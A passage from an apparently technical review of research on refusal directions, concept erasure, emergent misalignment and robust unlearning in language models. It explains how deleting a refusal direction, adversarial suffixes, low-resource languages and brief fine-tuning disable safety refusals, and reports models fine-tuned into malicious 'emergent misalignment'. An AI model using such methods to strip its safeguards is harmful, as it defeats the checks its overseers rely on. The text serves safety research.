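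The shared core is probably smaller than they report. They say that all 11 kinds of refusal share about 880 of the top 1,000 features, which is impossible if some pairs share only 731. A list of 1,000 may also include many features that barely distinguish refused from answered requests, which would inflate the overlap. The features' meanings are uncertain too. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for harmful public messages when given one set of prompts, and as requests for unsupported media when given another.

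### Harmfulness as a separate representation

A model that no longer refuses a harmful request may have stopped representing the request as harmful, or it may still represent the harm but no longer act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for the second explanation in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

They compared the stream at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the template that follows it. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model would go on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the template, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse them. Leaving out the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 59 percent in Llama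 3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

Averaging at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests, though the harmfulness direction did so much less often in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. To separate the directions' roles, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding a direction should produce "Certainly" if it makes the model represent the request as more harmful, and "No" if it only makes the model decline.

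| Request | Change to the activations | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

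The last row is the most direct evidence that information about harm remains when the signal to refuse is gone, although Zhao and colleagues subtracted the direction rather than deleting it. Similarly, after fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed.

The separation is sometimes incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues used the score to classify harmful requests that the unmodified models had answered, they classified 94 percent as harmful in Llama 2 but only 59 percent in Llama 3 and 55 percent in Qwen 2. The two newer models may therefore often fail to refuse because they do not represent the request as harmful. Persuasive prompts also sometimes lowered the harmfulness score, whereas adversarial suffixes and elaborate prompt templates mainly suppressed the refusal signal.

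After the refusal direction is deleted, the model can still answer questions about harm and can also produce the harmful content, so it must have stored that content all along. Refusal is therefore a clear example of blocked knowledge. The facts that ROME and MEMIT try to change are spread over many layers, and each fact needs its own content. The decision to refuse, by contrast, needs only a signal that is strong or weak, so thousands of requests can share the same one.

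### Refusal across languages

Earlier work found that the refusal direction computed from English prompts also works in other languages. Yet models often answer harmful requests in languages for which they have seen little training data. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts and a harmless counterpart of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of translated harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from about 8 percent in the five best-covered languages to over 70 percent in the nine least-covered ones. This share may include replies in which the model misunderstood the request, since the study counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal.

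In all but the five least-covered languages, linear probes generally distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well, even where the model seldom refused. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model often represents the harm, but that this representation does not align well enough with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In some of the least-covered languages, the probes did little better than chance, so the model seems to represent harm poorly there. The successful probes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the prompts in each pair differed only in the harmful phrase, and a probe could succeed by detecting particular words rather than a general representation of harm.

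Ifebi and colleagues also fitted cones of five directions and measured how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie along each. Only the main direction separated them across languages. In Qwen 2.5 7B, its gap was 9.7 in English and 5.3 on average in the other languages, while the other four directions had gaps near zero or below. Even along the main direction, the gap nearly vanished in the least-covered languages. They did not test the fitted directions by adding or deleting them, but the measurements suggest that the extra directions Wollschläger's group found may be partly specific to English or to related languages.

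### One decision, or late and brief training

Refusal could pass through few directions because it is one decision. A network can give the same refusal to requests about burglary and about poison, whereas recalling people's mother tongues requires a different answer for each person. It can therefore reuse a single signal for refusal, however long the training lasts. In support of this view, Zhao's group found that harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk while refusal directions were much more alike. Further support comes from the finding by Joad's group that adding any of their 11 directions causes refusal, and from the single direction that carries over between languages.

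Alternatively, refusal could be narrow because developers train it late and briefly, so the network learns only a small change to abilities it already has. Two findings fit this explanation: refusal relies on template tokens, which models learn to use during chat training, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples or fewer can largely reverse it. Deeb and Roger likewise found that gradient difference seemed to remove facts taught by fine-tuning but not facts from pretraining. However, easy reversal doesn't show that a behaviour is one-dimensional, because fine-tuning could undo a behaviour that uses twenty directions just as quickly.

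There is also evidence that refusal partly predates chat training. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models already refuse fairly often before chat training, and that refusal directions taken from chat models transfer to these untuned models. Chat training may then mostly strengthen a mechanism that pretraining created, although Joad and colleagues also describe that mechanism as much weaker in untuned models.

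Refusal more likely passes through few directions because it is one decision than because it is trained late, but late training better explains why it is so easy to undo. The available cases cannot settle this because they involve both a single decision and late training. For example, Xiang and colleagues restored unlearned facts along one direction, but that unlearning was brief and late, and it also trained the model to give one reply to many different questions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on refusals throughout pretraining and another on the same examples only at the end, then comparing how many independent directions control refusal in each.

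## What deleting a direction can and cannot erase

Deleting one direction can switch off refusal, even though many components contribute to it. For other behaviours, the same kind of deletion can fail or damage more than the engineer intended.

### Ten heads on one direction

In the ten-head example, each head adds 0.4 points to the logit of "German", which leads "French" by 2.0, so the model still answers "German" after losing any four heads. Suppose that all ten heads write along one unit vector $r$, and that the logit of "German" depends only on the component of the stream vector $h$ along $r$. Deleting $r$ from $h$ after the last of these heads then lowers the logit of "German" from 4.0 to 0 and the margin from 2.0 to −2.0.

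If the heads write along ten perpendicular directions instead, deleting one of them removes one head's contribution and lowers the margin to 1.6. An engineer would have to find and delete six directions before the model answered "French".

Deleting the stored vector $u$, which the model compares with the final stream to score "German", would still remove all ten contributions. But it would also set that word's logit to zero in every sentence, including those about Goethe or the Bundestag. Deleting one direction can always suppress an answer, but it is difficult to find a direction that is used largely by the unwanted behaviour alone.

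Self-repair can also weaken a deletion. Suppose that later components compensate for 70 percent of each head's loss and write along other directions. Deleting $r$ then lowers the margin by only 0.12 points per head, to 0.8, and the model still answers "German". If the later components also write along $r$, deleting $r$ again after them removes their contribution.

### When a linear probe can read a concept

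The refusal direction was a difference between two averages, so deleting it makes those averages equal. A linear probe predicts a concept from $b + w \cdot h$, where the number $b$ and the weights $w$ are learned in training. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than one that ignores $h$ if and only if the mean of $h$ is the same for every class of the concept.

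One half of the proof shows that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if all the class means are equal. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean, which is then the same for every class. The other half shows that a linear probe can learn something about the concept if two means differ, because tilting a constant probe slightly towards the difference lowers its loss.

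The theorem also gives the number of directions to delete. The weighted average of the $k$ class means is the overall mean, so the differences from it span at most $k-1$ dimensions. Removing those dimensions makes the class means equal. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, this meant removing 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions the probe used, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds. A classifier could still do better afterwards than always guessing the most common class.

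Belrose and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four points in two dimensions.

| Concept | Original point | After deleting $r$ | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| No | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| No | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

In the original data, the second coordinate minus the first is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", so a linear probe can classify every point correctly. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so $r = (0, 1)$. Deleting $r$ moves both means to (0, 0) and leaves one "yes" and one "no" at each remaining location.

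LEACE achieves the same with a smaller change. It moves the points by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for the plain deletion, because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts. Its formula is

$$h' = h - W^{+}P\,W\,(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

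### Why a failed probe proves little

A yes-or-no concept has two classes, so $k-1$ is one. Deleting one direction therefore reduces every linear probe at that layer and position to chance. This holds whether a single head wrote the concept or a hundred heads wrote it along unrelated directions, because the difference between the two class means is a single vector in either case. Since the theorem already predicts that probes will fall to chance, this result is not evidence that the network concentrates the concept in one place.

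Even the probe's failure is limited evidence, because the means coincide on the data the engineer used to compute them but may differ on other data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still rank examples when the means are equal. For instance, if the scores are −3, 1, 1 and 1 for "yes" and always 0 for "no", both means are 0, but a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example three times out of four.

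A deletion is far more informative if the behaviour itself disappears, because the theorem does not determine what the later layers will do. Those layers are nonlinear and can read the stream in many ways. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting one direction at every layer cut the number of replies that "derail" from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Deleting a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies, although it changed the text of most replies. The direction therefore matters for this behaviour in particular, but it does not account for all of it.

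### Traces that linear probes miss

Suppose the points for "yes" are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for "no" are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so no linear probe can read the concept and LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", and an MLP layer can approximate that product. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes linear erasure as protection against linear probes only.

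Something similar probably happens with parts of speech. After LEACE removes 17 dimensions, the vector for "table" may still identify the word, and a network that can identify the word can work out that it is usually a noun.

A linear classifier can also use the information that remains after erasure if it is trained to predict something else. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. The erasure makes the average vectors for men and women equal over all biographies, but the averages can still differ within each profession, for instance if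 the vectors of male and female nurses differ in one direction and those of male and female surgeons in the opposite direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats equality within each group as a separate requirement.

Methods that target nonlinear traces of a concept must remove more. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions were preserved, and in some configurations probes fell to nearly random accuracy. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

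### Layers that rebuild the concept

The guarantee covers only the site where the direction is deleted, and a transformer has many sites. Suppose an engineer deletes the direction that encodes a request's harmfulness from the last token position after layer 12. The vector at the word "burglary" is unchanged, and an attention head in layer 15 can copy the information from there back to the last position. Joad and colleagues therefore deleted their refusal directions before, within and after every layer.

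A later layer may also represent the concept along a different direction, so LEACE can be applied to each layer in turn. The engineer computes and applies the deletion for the first layer, runs the next layer on the changed vectors, and only then computes the next deletion. Belrose and colleagues warn that deletions computed separately on the unedited model may fail when applied together, because each one changes the input to later layers.

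A network's ability to rebuild a deleted concept also makes it hard to tell where the network uses it. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. Erasing it at any layer up to 8 hardly hurt BERT's predictions of missing words, and erasing it at layer 11 hurt them most. The researchers conclude that the concept has its effect mainly in layer 11. But the same pattern would appear if BERT used parts of speech throughout and its later layers could recompute them after an early deletion.

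Refusal may have backups of this kind. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A direction computed from the intact model would miss these features, because they are not active when the researcher takes the averages.

### What else lies along the direction

Deleting $r$ removes everything that lies along $r$, whatever it represents. Suppose the means of another concept's two classes are one unit apart, and the difference between them has a cosine of 0.6 with $r$. After the deletion, the means are 0.8 units apart. If the cosine were 0.95, they would be only 0.31 units apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that makes the class means of the unwanted concept coincide while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label of a chosen task. This is impossible when the concept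 and the task lie along exactly the same direction.

How much an erasure damages the model depends on the method, even when the erasure is equally complete. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured the models' loss on ordinary text in bits per byte. SAL, another method, also makes the class means equal but ignores correlations among the dimensions.

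| | Intact | Random dimensions deleted | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletions of the same size did almost nothing, so the models depend heavily on the dimensions that encode parts of speech. Both methods make the same probes fail at each layer, so the 1.51-bit difference between them in LLaMA 7B is avoidable damage. LEACE probably also removed more than grammar, because the two larger Pythia models did worse after it than a predictor that uses only word frequencies.

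### Emergent misalignment

Other behaviours besides refusal also seem to depend on few directions. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 adapter can cause it. The adapter is a small matrix added to the frozen weights, and like a ROME edit, it writes along only one direction.

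Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Ten of these strongly controlled the misalignment, and the one they call the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

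Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they computed a direction from the average difference between misaligned and aligned replies. They then copied one attention head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the residual stream turned towards that direction. Three heads ranked among the top five in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model lowered the share of misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medical advice, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for financial advice and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports advice.

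In a test on only nine prompts, changing five of the model's 576 heads removed between two fifths and three quarters of the misaligned behaviour, while replacing random heads from the same layers made little difference. The remaining misalignment must come from other parts of the network.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identifies a candidate cause of emergent misalignment that is present before any harmful training. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, and these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. Deleting the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero,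 while deleting a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

Nadaf found that blocking the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so that behaviour and the misalignment seem to share the subspace. When he instead edited the weights after fine-tuning, the misalignment survived. In the clearest case, about 97 percent of the signal re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

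Emergent misalignment may not always use the same direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from models fine-tuned on different data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Deleting the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the same model instead raised the rate to 15.28 percent. Deleting an almost perpendicular direction should have had little effect, so it probably removed something that had been keeping the model's answers acceptable.

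The measurements are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which scoring the same answers with different judges or thresholds substantially changed the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on minor properties of the training data, such as reply length, and that the evidence for stable internal signatures is limited. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model may therefore describe that model and its training data better than it describes misalignment in general.

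## Training methods that make removal last

To make a localized edit or delete a direction, an engineer has to know where the unwanted content is, and any content the engineer misses stays in the network. Some training methods don't depend on finding it. Developers can damage the whole network and repair only the wanted abilities, or control from the start of training what the network learns and where in the network it is stored.

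### Rebuilding a network from its outputs

Lee and colleagues first distilled an oracle, a model that had never seen the unwanted data, into a student with random starting weights. Real developers have no oracle, so the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers unlearned by gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set. For each teacher, the researchers trained a new network of the same design to match the teacher's probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text.

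The student models relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Only the unlearning step uses labels, so the developer needs them for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

How well distillation protects a model depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, maximum entropy left the teacher with 80 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62 and 6.8 percent, and distilling that teacher gave less protection.

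Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting it from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They call this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), and its starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ holds random weights like those of an untrained network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and gains 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then continues until the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has seen all the pretraining data once. The damage affects all weights alike, so the engineer doesn't have to know which ones hold Korean. The repair restores only what the teacher's outputs show.

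To measure what the damage achieves, Lee and colleagues compared the student's performance $P$ on the unwanted skill after relearning with that of two other models:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

A value of 0 means UNDO adds nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the student resists relearning as well as a model that never saw the data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute spent on repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. The noise scale mattered much less, and simply shrinking the weights also worked.

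At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. This comes on top of the original training, so lasting removal still took a lot of compute. Methods that used less compute did worse. RepNoise and another method designed to resist fine-tuning lost much of their effect over 500 steps of relearning.

The evidence from an existing pretrained model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise to Gemma-2-2B, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. It slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of attack, but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on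 only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training corpus contained. A company that has the whole corpus could test this. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) applies the same kind of damage in many small steps. During unlearning, it repeatedly merges the current weights with randomly initialized ones, until they resemble the weights of an untrained network. If each merge kept 90 percent of the current weights, 35 percent of the original values would remain after 10 merges and 10 percent after 22. As in UNDO, the trade-off is that every merge also damages abilities the developer wants to keep.

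### Moving far from the original weights

The amount of damage may also explain why some unlearned models resist relearning better than others. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training images, after which the classifiers got about 50 percent of those images right. Fine-tuning on only the retained images raised this to nearly 100 percent for a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without the forgotten images stayed at 50 percent, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information left in the unlearned weights, not from the fine-tuning data.

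Two properties of the weights predicted how well a model resisted. One is the distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The other is whether the network still works at the points on a straight line between them:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If the loss stays low along the whole line between the unlearned and original weights, fine-tuning can move the weights back towards the original without first making the model worse. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design methods that regularize the weights during unlearning, and report that these methods resist relearning better than any earlier one.

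Their experiments concern single images in a classifier, which are more like the random birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught Llama than like knowledge found in thousands of documents. But the link between distance and resistance also fits the language models that Xu's group studied, where a large shift in activations went with failure to recover the removed knowledge.

A large distance from the original weights does not prove removal. An engineer could reorder the neurons within a layer and rearrange their outgoing weights to match. Most weights would then be far from their original values, but the network would compute exactly the same outputs. Ordinary training is unlikely to do this, but because it is possible, a developer who optimizes for distance also has to run a relearning test.

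### Several blocks instead of one

Deeb and Roger found that retraining on some forgotten facts brought back the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspect that ordinary unlearning adds one shared block for the whole forget set, so that removing it for some facts removes it for all. Their method tries to create several blocks. It splits the forget set into parts $F_1, \dots, F_k$ and applies an existing unlearning method $U$ in $k$ steps:

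$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\ \text{forget } F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\ \text{retain } R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k\big)$$

When the material to be forgotten has three parts, A, B and C, the model first has to forget A while still answering questions about B and C. This should force it to develop a block that applies only to A. It then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three. If an attacker retrains the model on B, any block that covers B should disappear, but the one that applies only to A should stay.

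The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP questions split at random into three parts. The table shows accuracy on one part after retraining on another. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The attacker retrained on multiple-choice questions in some runs and on the texts those questions were based on in others.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Questions: RMU | Questions: layered RMU | Texts: RMU | Texts: layered RMU |
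|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

With RMU, layering protects in only one direction. It kept accuracy on A almost at chance when the attacker retrained on questions from C, but an attacker who retrained on A or B recovered C at least as easily as after plain RMU. Retraining on texts was a stronger attack than retraining on questions. When the attacker retrained on B, using texts cut layering's advantage on A from 10 points to 4. Qian and colleagues also layered SimNPO, a method related to gradient ascent, which lowered accuracy after retraining on questions by 3 to 14 points in all six combinations.

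An attacker probably wouldn't know how the developer had split the data, but wouldn't need to. If the three parts are equally large, ten randomly chosen forgotten facts include at least one from A more than 98 percent of the time. Nobody has shown how many such facts it takes to remove A's block, because the researchers always retrained on whole parts. They also left open whether layering withstands fine-tuning on unrelated data.

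Layering uses more compute than a single unlearning run and needs careful tuning at each step. The model also has to learn to distinguish every pair of parts, which is 3 pairs for three parts but 45 for ten. The researchers accepted models that had lost up to 10 percent of their accuracy on the retain set. The method is best understood as a stronger block on access to the knowledge, because it isn't designed to erase it.

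### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Removing knowledge is unnecessary if the model never acquires it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out texts about biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

- A keyword list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents, flags every text that contains at least two of the terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contain fewer and stay in without further checks.
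- A small classifier reads each flagged text and estimates whether it really concerns the unwanted subject. This takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model.

The stronger of the two filters skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged text, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Models trained on data from either filter scored about as well on tests of unrelated abilities as the model trained on unfiltered data.

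Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so the full set is a poor test of whether a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance.

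They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack, while the best earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. They also compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

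Unlike the facts in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, the texts in this attack cover the same subject as the test questions, so a network that knows nothing about biological threats can learn from them. The 10,000 steps therefore measure how much training it takes to teach the model, and the most any removal method can achieve is to make that teaching necessary.

The compute needed is small in absolute terms, as one attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers would find good data harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

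A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models on them with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed to use it, so the two defences are complementary. But no combination of them withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

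Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which filtering toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to push into harmful replies, even after safety training. They suspect that a fact about a virus comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text.

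They also added false biology texts to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the texts made the models better at guessing, since false texts shouldn't be able to teach correct facts.

### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

Filtering removes only the hazardous texts it finds. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* study catches 98 percent of hazardous texts at a precision of 44 percent. More than half of the texts it flags are therefore harmless, and the model still trains on the 2 percent of hazardous texts that the classifier misses.

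An alternative is to let the network learn from everything but control which weights learn what. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing only the backward pass, the step in which training calculates how to adjust each weight. If $a$ is the output of some component on a token, they replace it with

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The component's output is the same for every value of $m$. With $m = 1$ training proceeds normally, and with $m = 0$ the token can't change the weights through that output.

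One removal method adds extra neurons to some layers, trains the network so that words from the forget set mainly update those neurons, and then deletes them. A short round of fine-tuning on the retain set repairs some of the damage.

The researchers tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentions trees, forests or woodland. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted relearning best, and routing did only as well as RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage routing did to the model. Performance on the other stories also fell as they routed more data.

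Routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. It occurs because ordinary training slows down as a word becomes more probable. Suppose the designated neurons have learned from labelled stories to predict "forest" with a probability of 0.9. When an unlabelled story contains the word, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of only 0.1, so the rest of the network is trained only weakly to make the same prediction.

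In another experiment, the researchers routed a single token, " California", to one dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Their largest test is less convincing. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 tokens about viruses and genetics to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on texts about biological threats (by 1.69). They then fine-tuned the model on web text and briefly retrained it on two threat-related texts. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on threat-related texts, compared with 0.03 on web text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, 0.18 means a real but modest drop of about 17 percent in the typical probability of the correct next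 word.

### Masking the weights instead of the activations

Shilov and colleagues improved the method with selective gradient masking, which blocks the gradients of the weights themselves. In each layer they reserve a few components for the unwanted subject, such as one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096. Texts labelled as belonging to the subject update only the reserved weights. When the network trains on texts labelled as safe, the reserved weights are temporarily set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled texts update all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

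To study the effect of texts that a classifier misses, the researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a share of the Spanish text unlabelled and worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish.

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

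In the largest model, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7 percent. A filter has 100 percent leakage by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but nobody knows whether it would keep falling in models a thousand times larger.

A more realistic test involved removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. One filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. After removal, each model was fine-tuned on equal parts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on the full dataset.

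| | Fine-tuning steps until biology returned | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on the finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking thus resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did, while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Part of this resistance may only reflect a slightly worse model. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early, at the same general loss as the masked model, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages. Masking also slows training, by the equivalent of 5 or 6 percent more compute.

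Doubts remain about scale. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than the share of dangerous material in a normal training set. The models were also too small to answer WMDP questions, so the researchers measured only loss. They expect a masked model to use information from the prompt just as a filtered model does.

### What each method costs and when it has to start

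The table compares the methods by their best results. The step counts are not comparable because the researchers used different models and stopped their attacks at different points.

| Method | Choice of what to remove | Best result against relearning | Cost | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation and UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | After training | As slow to relearn as a filtered model, with 100 million parameters | 60–80% of a full retraining at the strongest setting | General knowledge fell in Gemma-2-2B |
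| Weight-space regularization (Siddiqui and colleagues) | After training | Better than earlier unlearning methods | Further training of the finished model | Evidence from image classifiers |
| Layered unlearning (Qian and colleagues) | After training | 17 points lower than plain RMU in the best case | Several unlearning runs, with tuning for each | Retraining on the part forgotten first, or on raw text |
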